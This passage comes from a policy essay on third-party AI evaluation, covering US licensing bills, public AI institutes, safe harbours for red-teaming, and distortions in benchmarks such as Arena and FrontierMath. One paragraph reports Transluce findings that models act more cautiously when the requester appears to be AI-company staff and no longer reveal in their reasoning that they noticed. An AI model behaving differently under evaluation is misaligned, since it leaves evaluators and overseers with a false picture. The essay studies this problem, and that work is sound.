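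- The company cannot retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that would survive a dispute.
- Access matches that of the company's own highly privileged staff, including candid one-to-one conversations with employees, except where customers' data needs protection.

Neither of the two main programmes clearly meets all five conditions, because OpenAI's assessors and Anthropic's evaluators other than METR seem to have less access than the fifth requires.

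The letter cites the Forum's earlier standard, AEF-1, as an example of turning such principles into fixed terms, and notes that Transluce, METR and SecureBio were early adopters. METR used it for its May 2026 risk report on four companies. Such a standard lets readers see whether an evaluator worked under acceptable conditions, but it cannot make a company accept those conditions, which supporters of licensing think the law should do.

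### The American laws and bills

American lawmakers have adopted parts of the IVO model in quite different combinations. The table relies mainly on the list Kalkar and colleagues compiled in October 2026, with later changes added.

| Law or bill | Who must undergo assessment | By whom | For what | Status and start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Nobody; companies may volunteer | IVOs that a state agency designates | Risks of an AI system or model | Signed 9 September 2026; criteria for IVOs due by 1 January 2028 |
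| California AB 1405 | Nobody; the duties fall on auditors | Auditors on a state register | Compliance with state law | Signed September 2026; auditors must register by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Nobody; companies may volunteer | Up to five IVOs that the state approves | Risks and harms, by state standards | Passed May 2026, as a pilot |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, every year | Competent, financially independent auditors; no licensing body named | Catastrophic risks | Law since July 2026; audits start in 2028 |
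| FRONTIER AI Act (federal) | Very large frontier developers, every six months | IVOs with a licence from the Department of Commerce | Catastrophic risks | Introduced July 2026 |
| Great American AI Act (federal draft) | Developers of frontier models, every six months | IVOs with a licence from the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Catastrophic risks | Discussion draft, June 2026; not introduced |
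| California AB 1, the ASSURE Act | Companies spending over $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development | Embedded evaluators that the state assigns | Catastrophic risks | Introduced 7 December 2026 |

None of the enacted laws both licenses verifiers and requires companies to undergo assessment. California will license verifiers but will not require companies to hire them, while Illinois will require audits but will not require the auditors to be licensed.

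California's main law, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), lets an IVO accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, as long as payment does not depend on the result. The IVO must be free of the company's control, and the agency must set procedures for suspending an IVO over conflicts of interest, misleading reports or poor security. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit to one of the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, which gives companies some reason to volunteer for an audit. Connecticut offers a similar incentive by letting companies that pass use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases.

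Both federal texts come from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, the bill takes up one part of their earlier draft. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would also override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. If Congress passed the draft as written, it could conflict with some of California's proposed requirements, and perhaps with the Illinois audits.

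Most of the mandatory schemes deal only with catastrophic risks. Kalkar and colleagues object that this reflects the developers' priorities and overlooks more common harms. They point to a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only on an imminent risk of a disaster that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. A screening model that wrongly rejected thousands of applicants would fall outside that definition. Of the enacted schemes, Connecticut's pilot seems the closest to covering such a case, because its IVOs assess whole AI systems against the state's standards of harm, but the pilot is voluntary.

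California may soon go further. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom convened a group of experts: Jason Goldman, a former White House official, and the academics Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The group advised on a state report, which the governor's office summarised in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The report recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing and verification "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment". The summary calls this mandatory ongoing third-party oversight. It does not mention embedded evaluators, but outsiders would probably need people inside the company to verify every stage of training.

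AB 1 makes embedding explicit. According to *ASSURE Act* (2026), a summary from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office, the state would assign the evaluators, so companies could no longer choose them. Mowshowitz writes in *RTFB* (2026) that AB 1 and a companion bill implement the report's recommendations and in places go beyond them. He strongly supports AB 1 but expects technical corrections. Newsom leaves office in January. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

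### Licences for tests that may not be ready

The main objection to licensing is that it could give weak tests official authority. A buyer or judge who knows that the state has approved a verifier may assume that its methods are sound, when often nobody knows whether they are. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology similarly criticizes OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law for relying on third-party audits and risk evaluations that require methods that do not yet exist.

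In one example of the difficulty, reported by Krywko, researchers at Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the person appeared to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer reveal in their written reasoning that they have recognised the person. An embedded evaluator using a company laptop may look much like an employee to a model, and so may see slightly more careful behaviour than the public does. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the field does not really know how to solve this problem.

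There are also too few people qualified to do audits. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, calls embedding auditors alongside employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Having the state assign auditors, as in AB 1, would not prevent this, because auditors can become friends with the staff no matter who sent them.

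Kalkar and colleagues reply that lawmakers can phase in companies' duties as verifiers' methods improve. A standards body would separate the questions verifiers can already answer reliably from those they cannot, and verifiers would have to disclose when no reliable method exists. Each licence would cover a particular kind of work, so a specialist in classroom tutors could not certify a model's cyberattack abilities. Forensic science has a precedent, "scientific foundation reviews", which examine the evidence for a method and the limits of what it can show.

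This is a good reply for many audit questions. A verifier can check today whether a company ran the tests it described on the version it released, and whether its staff followed the company's own policy. It is much harder to determine whether a model would deceive its overseers in unfamiliar circumstances, and a licence should not imply that anyone can do so.

The existing laws follow this plan only loosely. They set later dates but don't ensure that the tests will be ready by then. The Illinois audits begin in 2028 however good the methods are, and the law names no body to license the auditors. California does require its agency to review the criteria regularly and to state that publishing them endorses no AI system. But its courts may consider an audit even if its tests are poor, so the objection is strongest there and in Connecticut.

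Waiting for better tests is also risky. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the dilemma that making rules too early can entrench ineffective policies, while making them too late leaves serious risks unchecked. Meanwhile, the companies publish safety claims based on many of the same immature tests, and most buyers cannot tell how weak the evidence is. A licensed verifier with a duty to report insufficient evidence could tell them, even before it had a better test.

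## The case for public institutes and for researchers who need no invitation

A licensed verifier would still depend on fees from the AI companies it assesses, whether they pay it directly or through a common fund. Supporters of public institutes want measurement that doesn't depend on the companies' fees or agreement, as do those who would let academics, journalists and affected groups test AI systems without permission.

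Both groups treat measurement as a public good, the economists' term for something that many people can use at once and is hard to withhold from those who did not pay. If a university finds that a popular screening model rejects too many suitable women, every employer and applicant can use the finding. Each employer therefore has little reason to fund the study, and the company that sells the model may have reason to stop it. Supporters conclude that measurement needs public money, or at least legal protection.

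### What governments can do that private testers cannot

When the British government founded its institute, it argued in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that companies' own safety research follows no common standard. It also argued that only governments can run tests related to national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge.

Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, accept a narrower version of the point about secrecy. A test of whether a model could help someone engineer a pathogen might draw on classified data about existing pathogens, and private firms can do little work with the most secret material. But much biological testing needs no security clearance. For example, a tester can learn a lot by asking a model to troubleshoot ordinary laboratory methods.

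Companies and the evaluators they pay may both prefer favourable results, so Thurnherr and colleagues would give publicly accountable bodies a larger role the more important it is to prevent a harm. They don't want civil servants to build every test, because work done entirely inside government is expensive and does not help other evaluators develop. An institute could also hire specialists for joint projects or give grants to independent groups. If a danger is near and no good test exists, they would let whoever is fastest build one, which may well be a company.

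Some public measurement needs no AI institute. Statistics offices ask employers about their use of AI, the US standards agency tests face recognition systems, and EU law lets vetted researchers request data from large online platforms.

### The British, American and European institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It reports £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million for the institute (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

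Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much smaller. It sits within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced the new name, and Lutnick shifted the centre's focus to national security and foreign AI. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's funding for the 2026 fiscal year at about $15 million, a third of it from a temporary loan. IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration's AI plan assigns to it, but the administration requested $27 million for 2027. To match the share of government spending that Britain devotes to its institute, the United States would need to spend $850 million a year.

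Pay limits make the shortage worse. In its estimate, IFP assumes that technical staff earn $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, and that CAISI would need special authority to pay senior researchers enough to compete with industry. Both institutes have still attracted prominent people. Paul Christiano, who formerly led OpenAI's work on aligning models, is head of AI safety at CAISI, and Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, led OpenAI's governance team. Critics who think METR is socially too close to the companies could reasonably raise the same concern about public institutes.

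The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal powers that the other two lack. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models. If the documents are not enough to show whether a developer is complying, or if a model may pose a risk across the EU, the office can evaluate the model, and its access may include source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect only in August 2026, so the office has had little time to use them.

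| Institute | Power to compel evidence | Money and staff | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | None | £66 million a year, plus an additional £120 million announced in October 2026; over 100 technical staff | By agreement, often before release |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | None | About $15 million in 2026; less than a third of the UK institute's staff | By agreement |
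| EU AI Office | Documents and model access, backed by fines | Totals not comparable, because the office also promotes AI research and adoption | Can be compulsory |

The British institute's record suggests that voluntary access can achieve a lot. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, compares the safety documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and that Anthropic published with its Mythos and Fable models. Both companies list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, and none from CAISI. Neither institute can compel companies to cooperate, so the difference is probably due partly to money and staff.

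Companies have good reason to welcome someone who finds their security flaws for free, but much less reason to hand over logs that show how many applicants a model rejected, or to allow more time for testing when a release date is near. The British institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for independent experts to be able to check how developers manage risks. He asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026), but he could not require them to accept it.

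A power to compel disclosure would therefore matter most for evidence that companies gain nothing by sharing, which probably includes most evidence about effects on people. Even the EU's powers would supply only part of that evidence. They cover model developers, so in the hiring example the employer's records would still have to come from elsewhere.

### Political pressure and secret results

A public institute depends on politicians' support, even though it doesn't need the companies' money. Transformer reports that in April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as head of CAISI, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. In The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), the Commerce Department says instead that it chose another director, Chris Fall, while Burns was still going through the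 hiring formalities. In May the department deleted a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected to the June decision in a letter to the White House (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He pointed out that CAISI had published serious security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which helped American businesses avoid them, and asked the White House to allow publication "to the extent possible". An institute's work can also go unused. CAISI seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the administration imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, but according to Transformer its findings had little influence on the decision.

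On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered a separate, secret testing process. *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026) requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop classified benchmarks of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The process is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create compulsory licences or approvals. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, has only a consulting role.

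Secrecy is as easy to defend here as it is for tests on biological weapons, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether the benchmarks are valid or whether the NSA applies its threshold evenly. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, who supported the order overall but called this discretion a "dangerous precedent". He feared that the government could use it against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic, which was then in a legal dispute with the administration over a Pentagon contract.

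This worry would be more serious if the tests were compulsory, because the power to compel evidence, although it would let an institute learn more, would also give a hostile government more to use against a company. The best protection is probably to set an institute's duties and its right to publish in law, as many countries do for their statistics offices and state auditors. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's current duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million, without obliging companies to cooperate. Ministers can redirect the British institute too, since it is a directorate of their own department, and they have already changed its remit once.

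### Testing without permission

Anyone with an account can test a public AI product, but a serious test often breaks the rules for using it. To find out whether a model's safeguards work, a researcher has to try to make it produce harmful material, which the company's terms of service forbid. The company may close the account, ending the project, or threaten to sue.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two promises to researchers. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows accepted rules for reporting flaws, such as warning the company before publishing. The second, a technical safe harbour, is a promise not to suspend researchers' accounts for such work. Since companies cannot easily tell a researcher from an attacker, universities or other trusted bodies could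 vet researchers in advance, and anyone with a suspended account could appeal.

Suppose a journalist sends a company's hiring model 2,000 pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's name. The company's automated monitoring might treat the burst of near-identical requests as abuse and close the account. With both promises in place, the journalist could show the plan for the test, get the account back and publish without fear of a lawsuit.

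Attackers might pose as researchers. The vetting is meant to screen them out, and the legal promise would protect only people who had followed the rules. A court could check afterwards whether they had. Neither promise would oblige a company to reveal anything that an ordinary user cannot see, so an uninvited tester would still have no usage logs and no access before release.

The companies' response has been partial. Many already protected people who look for conventional security flaws. At an October 2024 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said the law also needs to explicitly protect tests for bias, discrimination and harmful outputs. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI described the company's network of outside red-teamers, its specialist assessments and the research it supports.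 These are useful, but in each case OpenAI picks the people it works with.

OpenAI and Anthropic also give some researchers free use of their models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the published terms of these programmes as of December 2025. The access is for a single project, researchers must apply again to continue, and the companies' usage policies still apply. Neither company makes public its rules on what the researchers may publish. On this evidence, the companies have done more to subsidise testing than to protect people who test uninvited. A voluntary safe harbour also leaves researchers dependent on the company's permission, because the company can withdraw it. A safe harbour set in law would remove that dependence.

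### Catastrophic and everyday harms

Critics say both public institutes and private verifiers concentrate on disasters and neglect more ordinary harm. When the British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in 2025, it also stopped focusing on bias and freedom of speech, according to DIGIT, a Scottish technology news site. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "neglect the AI harms that most impact people".

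Kalkar and colleagues criticise the thresholds in Anthropic's draft bill, which are 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. These thresholds apply only to an imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that has escaped human control. If a hiring model wrongly rejected 100,000 people and each lost $10,000 in wages, the damage would also be $1 billion, but the government could not act under the bill because it excludes harms of that type, however large.

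The main defence of the priority is that catastrophes are irreversible. If a hiring model is biased, researchers can discover it after release, the company can correct it and courts can compensate some of the victims. Most of that would be impossible after an engineered pandemic, so the measurement has to happen beforehand. Burnham similarly warned of a "dangerous tipping point" as AI systems come closer to building their successors without human control. Governments also have classified knowledge that is particularly useful for these risks, and an institute with a small staff has to choose what to measure. A high threshold for intervention limits the discretion that worried Londoño.

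This is a good argument for a high bar for blocking a model, but a much weaker one against measurement, since counting rejected applicants doesn't stop anyone from releasing a model. Everyday harms are not always reversible either. A family that wrongly loses its benefits may be evicted before anyone corrects the mistake. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey whose respondents found independent verification most useful where harm is "severe or hard to reverse", which would include such an eviction as well as a pandemic.

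The priority would matter less if other bodies had the money and access to measure everything else. Britain has begun to fund some of this work, as the October 2026 package also includes £10 million a year to study how AI will reshape jobs. The AI Security Institute still does some research on ordinary users, including a large study of how chatbots persuade people. But *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that the government was struggling to agree which risks its rules should address. The EU's law is written more broadly. Its definition of systemic risk includes effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole, so the AI Office could investigate more than disasters if it chose to.

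### Who designs a test and who controls it

Permission to test is of limited use to people who cannot run the test. Adan and colleagues studied this problem in twelve African AI evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025, using a framework with four dimensions:

- Power: who decides what to test and how to score it, and who controls the computing power, data, money and model access that the test needs?
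- Access: on what terms can the evaluators use those resources, and for how long?
- Adequacy: is the test rigorous, and does it suit the place where people will use the AI?
- Independence: can the evaluators choose their targets, publish the results and repeat the work without someone else's approval?

Three researchers separately coded every project from public documents, then discussed their differences until they agreed. They recorded authority over the design and authority over the resources as African-led, partial or external. Where Africans took part in an evaluation, the researchers rated those participants' independence as none, minimal, partial or high.

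African teams led the design of eight projects. Two reviewed documents and ran no models. Of the other six, only Sunbird AI in Uganda and SAfriSenti in South Africa fully controlled their resources, and only these two reached high independence. Lelapa AI had partial control, and the other three relied on outside resources, mostly short-term credits from technology companies.

Cost did not always prevent this kind of research. SAfriSenti, which analysed the sentiment of tweets in five Southern African languages, had no dedicated funding and relied on volunteers, university computers and paid cloud services. Sunbird's speech recognition study used about 20 hours on high-end processors, which a foundation grant paid for.

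Adan and colleagues acknowledge that resources and independence are linked partly by definition. They count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence, so a team without secure resources could hardly score high. Some of the coding is also debatable. Lelapa used free Microsoft credits and is coded as having partial control, while AfroBench, a benchmark covering 64 African languages, also ran on credits and is coded as having none. One difference is that Lelapa owned the model it tested.

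To see whether the pattern was limited to Africa, Adan and colleagues also coded the roles of ten public institutes in three joint tests that an international network of AI safety institutes held in 2024 and 2025. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. Singapore and the UK had a leading role in all three.

Kenya, the network's only African member, gained a say in what the tests contained but not in how they were run. In the February 2025 exercise, its staff checked models' answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. In July, when the institutes tested AI agents, the Kenyan staff also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and set the scoring method. The automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Kenyan staff were well placed to notice scoring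 errors in Kiswahili but had little control over the tool that made them.

France, South Korea and Australia all contributed new elements to the July exercise and also ran tests, so Kenya was the only such contributor with no recorded runs. Canada, a wealthy country, has no recorded runs in any exercise, so national wealth doesn't fully explain the difference. The EU AI Office, by contrast, ran cybersecurity tests in July that others had designed. The published reports don't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run models, and they may leave out some of what the participants did.

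Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant in a joint test get its own access to the models and computing power for several years, and lead at least one part of the work, including the scoring. A shared platform is probably cheaper for a single exercise. But Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate of several years, and public records show no dedicated computing power for it. If a new model came out, the institute might have to ask another country to rerun the fraud tasks its own staff wrote.

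## Does control of a benchmark distort what it shows?

The four views of who should test AI systems first diverge over whether a company's control of a test makes the result misleading. Supporters of company-led testing think invited outsiders can correct any bias, while critics think outsiders often can't. A company can improve its results without falsifying anything. It can choose which tests to report, try many versions of a model and publish the best score, change the test conditions between releases, pay for the questions or see them in advance, train on similar material, or drop a test. There are documented cases of most of these practices, but some show much more distortion than others.

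### Choosing what to report

Reuel and colleagues graded how much detail developers and outsiders published on seven social topics, and found that developers published less than outsiders on every one. In a statistical model that allowed for the year and the type of developer, the odds of a higher grade were roughly 9 to 100 times lower for developers' reports than for outsiders'. Part of that gap comes from how the researchers chose the outside studies, so the differences between topics, and within one company over time, are more informative. The table gives six companies' average grades on the study's scale of 0 to 3.

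| Company | Hateful or violent content | Bias | Environmental cost | Privacy | Data and moderation labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.33 | 1.22 | 0 | 0.11 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Google | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.13 | 1.27 | 0.67 |
| Meta | 1.75 | 1.50 | 2.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Mistral | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 1.29 | 1.47 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Interviewees told the researchers that companies worry that hateful output could damage their reputations. One said that bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate, although some companies publish tests of political bias. Another called the environment "a touchy subject".

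Environmental impact is the clearest case of companies choosing not to report something, because their earlier reports show that they can measure it. Meta also published detailed bias results for OPT and the first two Llama models, but only vague remarks about bias with the latest release in the study. Reporting by Google and Anthropic declined in a similar way.

Commercial interest can't be the whole explanation. Non-profit developers' reports were no more detailed than companies', and nobody has reliable methods for assessing some topics, such as privacy. Emissions are also hard to calculate because they depend partly on where the data centre is, and one interviewee said some computing providers won't disclose even its zip code.

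### Publishing the best of many versions

The best-documented case of selective scoring comes from a leaderboard that no AI company runs. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed AI models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores using the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of one AI model beating another depends only on the gap between their scores. On Arena's scale, a lead of 20 points means winning about 53% of votes.

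In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that companies could test many unreleased versions privately without publishing the scores. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in early 2025, before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. They found no private versions from academic groups. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard.

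A company that submits several versions of a model and publishes only the best score gains an advantage from luck alone. Suppose the versions are equally good, and each score contains independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation *s*. On average, the highest score is then too high by about 0.56*s* for two versions, 1.5*s* for 10, 2*s* for 27 and 2.25*s* for 50. If *s* is 10 points, a company that tries 27 versions gains about 20 points.

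Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting the same Cohere model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, correctly replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that this was ordinary statistical noise. The margins of error were about 20 points each way, which implies a standard error of about 10, and two such scores often differ by 17 points. But a company that picks the best of many scores exploits this same noise.

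The two sides disagreed more about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues gave their simulated gain as about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. By the formula above, those gains require an *s* of about 65 and 27 respectively, far more than the noise in their own experiment. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. That implies an *s* of about 5, so 27 versions would yield about 10 points. Even a gain of 10 to 20 points can move a model past several rivals.

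This gain also fades. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note supporting the reply, points out that the leaderboard keeps collecting votes after a model's release. If a score based on 3,000 votes is 20 points too high, 3,000 more votes would cut the excess to about 10 points, and 27,000 more would cut it to about 2. The launch-day headline would still use the inflated score.

The note also distinguishes luck from real differences between versions. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger Cohere model, they scored 1097 and 1059. If the first really was better, choosing it was sensible, and benchmarks are partly meant to help developers choose. But this justification holds only if the company then releases the version it tested. Meta's Llama 4 entry, however, was a version customised to please voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's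 operators said Meta should have made that clearer. Willison also objected that the operators' response to the paper avoided the paper's most interesting point, the unpublished scores.

LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said any developer could submit private versions, its policy had been public since March 2024, and it had helped Cohere test nine models. It also promised to state explicitly that companies could test several versions, which suggests the policy had not made this clear. The table compares the paper's recommendations with the current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

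| Recommendation | Current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Not adopted; Arena gives these results privately to the developer |
| Set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time | Not adopted; the only limit is the system's capacity |
| Retire open and closed models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Choose models for contests by how uncertain their scores are | Not adopted; public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments |
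| List every retired model | Adopted |

Arena also marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, and removes a model if the released version differs from the one tested early. These changes deal with most of the luck and with cases like Llama 4, but the public still can't see how many versions a company tried.

Arena now has a commercial interest too, because some of the companies it ranks are its customers. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that Arena's annualised revenue from selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses reached $100 million in June 2026. In October it raised money at a valuation of $3.1 billion and said the world needed a neutral third party to test AI, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

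### Changing the test conditions

Two scores on the same benchmark may come from quite different tests. For example, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 software-repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified and gave it three tools, including one for planning. For Claude 4 it used all 500 tasks, removed the planning tool and turned off extended reasoning. It turned reasoning back on for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI used 477 tasks from o3-mini onwards.

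Leaving out 23 of the benchmark's 500 tasks can change a model's score. A model that solves 350 of the remaining 477 scores 73.4%. On all 500, it would score 70% if it failed the other 23, or 74.6% if it solved them. Anthropic also changed the number of runs it averaged from 5 to 25 and back to 5. Better tools and more reasoning often raise a score, while averaging more runs makes it more precise without raising it on average.

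None of this proves that a company chose its conditions to get a better score. Technical failures can spoil some runs just before a launch, and a company can reasonably argue that its model should use the tools it was trained with. But a buyer who compares the headline scores may mistake a change in the test for a change in the model.

OpenAI changed some of the evaluation results in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra after launching the model on 3 September 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement. Astra's reported hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, fell from 4.2% to 2% within hours and returned to 4.2% the next day. On a mathematics benchmark, the score listed for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Other changes favoured Anthropic, whose scores on a health benchmark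 rose. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates.

The changes therefore don't show a consistent bias, but outsiders could do little to check them. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford told Forlini that OpenAI's technical document didn't give the number of questions in the hallucination test. Arena documents its changes better. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, for example, Arena changed how it scores AI agents' failed commands in October 2026 because the old rules had misjudged some of them.

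The same launch shows what an independent tester can add. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 99.99% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark. The ARC Prize Foundation, which created the benchmark, measured 99.9% with a particularly powerful harness (the software and tools around the model) and 63% with the benchmark's standard harness. The foundation confirmed OpenAI's result and also provided a score that is easier to compare with those of other models.

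### Paying for the questions and seeing the answers

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems made by Epoch AI, a research institute. OpenAI paid for it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see all the problems and solutions except the solutions to 50 that Epoch was preparing to hold back. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems.

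Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know about these terms. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement publicly, and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. However, the contract had not stopped Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor. Epoch acknowledged that it should have been more open. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems.

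Suspicion grew when Epoch's score for o3 came out well below OpenAI's. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* recounts that OpenAI had said the model solved more than 25% of the problems. Epoch's own test of the released model, published the following April, gave about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, a stronger harness or a different subset of problems. The gap is good evidence that test conditions affected the scores, but it does little to show that OpenAI misused its access.

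The held-back problems allow a more direct check. If a model had benefited from OpenAI's access, it should do better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI could see. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports this comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro:

| Problems | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch held them back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

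The differences point in opposite directions and neither is statistically significant. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems across two runs, five of them in the held-back set. These results show no sign of a large advantage, but with only 53 held-back problems in the lower tiers, the comparison could easily miss an advantage of 10 percentage points.

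In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of its FrontierMath benchmark after finding errors in 42% of the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 338 remaining problems, 43 of them in Tier 4, and discloses OpenAI's funding and exclusive access to a subset of the problems. Astra's reported 97.6% on Tier 4 matches solving 40 of the 41 problems that are not public. If the score covers all 41, Astra must have solved nearly all the problems held back from OpenAI too, so access to solutions can explain very little of the score.

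Epoch has since found ways to reduce the problem. For a set of unsolved problems, it sells access to the programs that check answers and promises everyone the same terms (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath*). *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) uses 68 mathematical conjectures that were open in August 2026, and a computer checks each proof. No sponsor could have seen the answers because nobody had them. Astra solved 3% of the conjectures in the first tests, with a budget of $300 per problem. This approach works only where a computer can check a new answer, which rules out most questions about effects on people.

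### Training on test material

A developer can also raise a score by training on material that resembles the test. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training mix. They compared each with a Llama model on 500 difficult Arena requests, using another AI model as the judge. As the share of Arena data increased, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then to 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, did not improve (66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%).

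LMArena replied that a fixed set of 500 requests judged by an AI is not the live leaderboard. The copies may also have really become better at conversation, which a knowledge test would not detect. The experiment shows how Arena data can affect a score, but not that any company used the data this way.

Companies had the opportunity to tune their models to the leaderboard, however. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the leaderboard's data. Of the requests users made in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word the next month. Arena still gives developers conversations from private tests to help them improve their models.

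### Dropping a test

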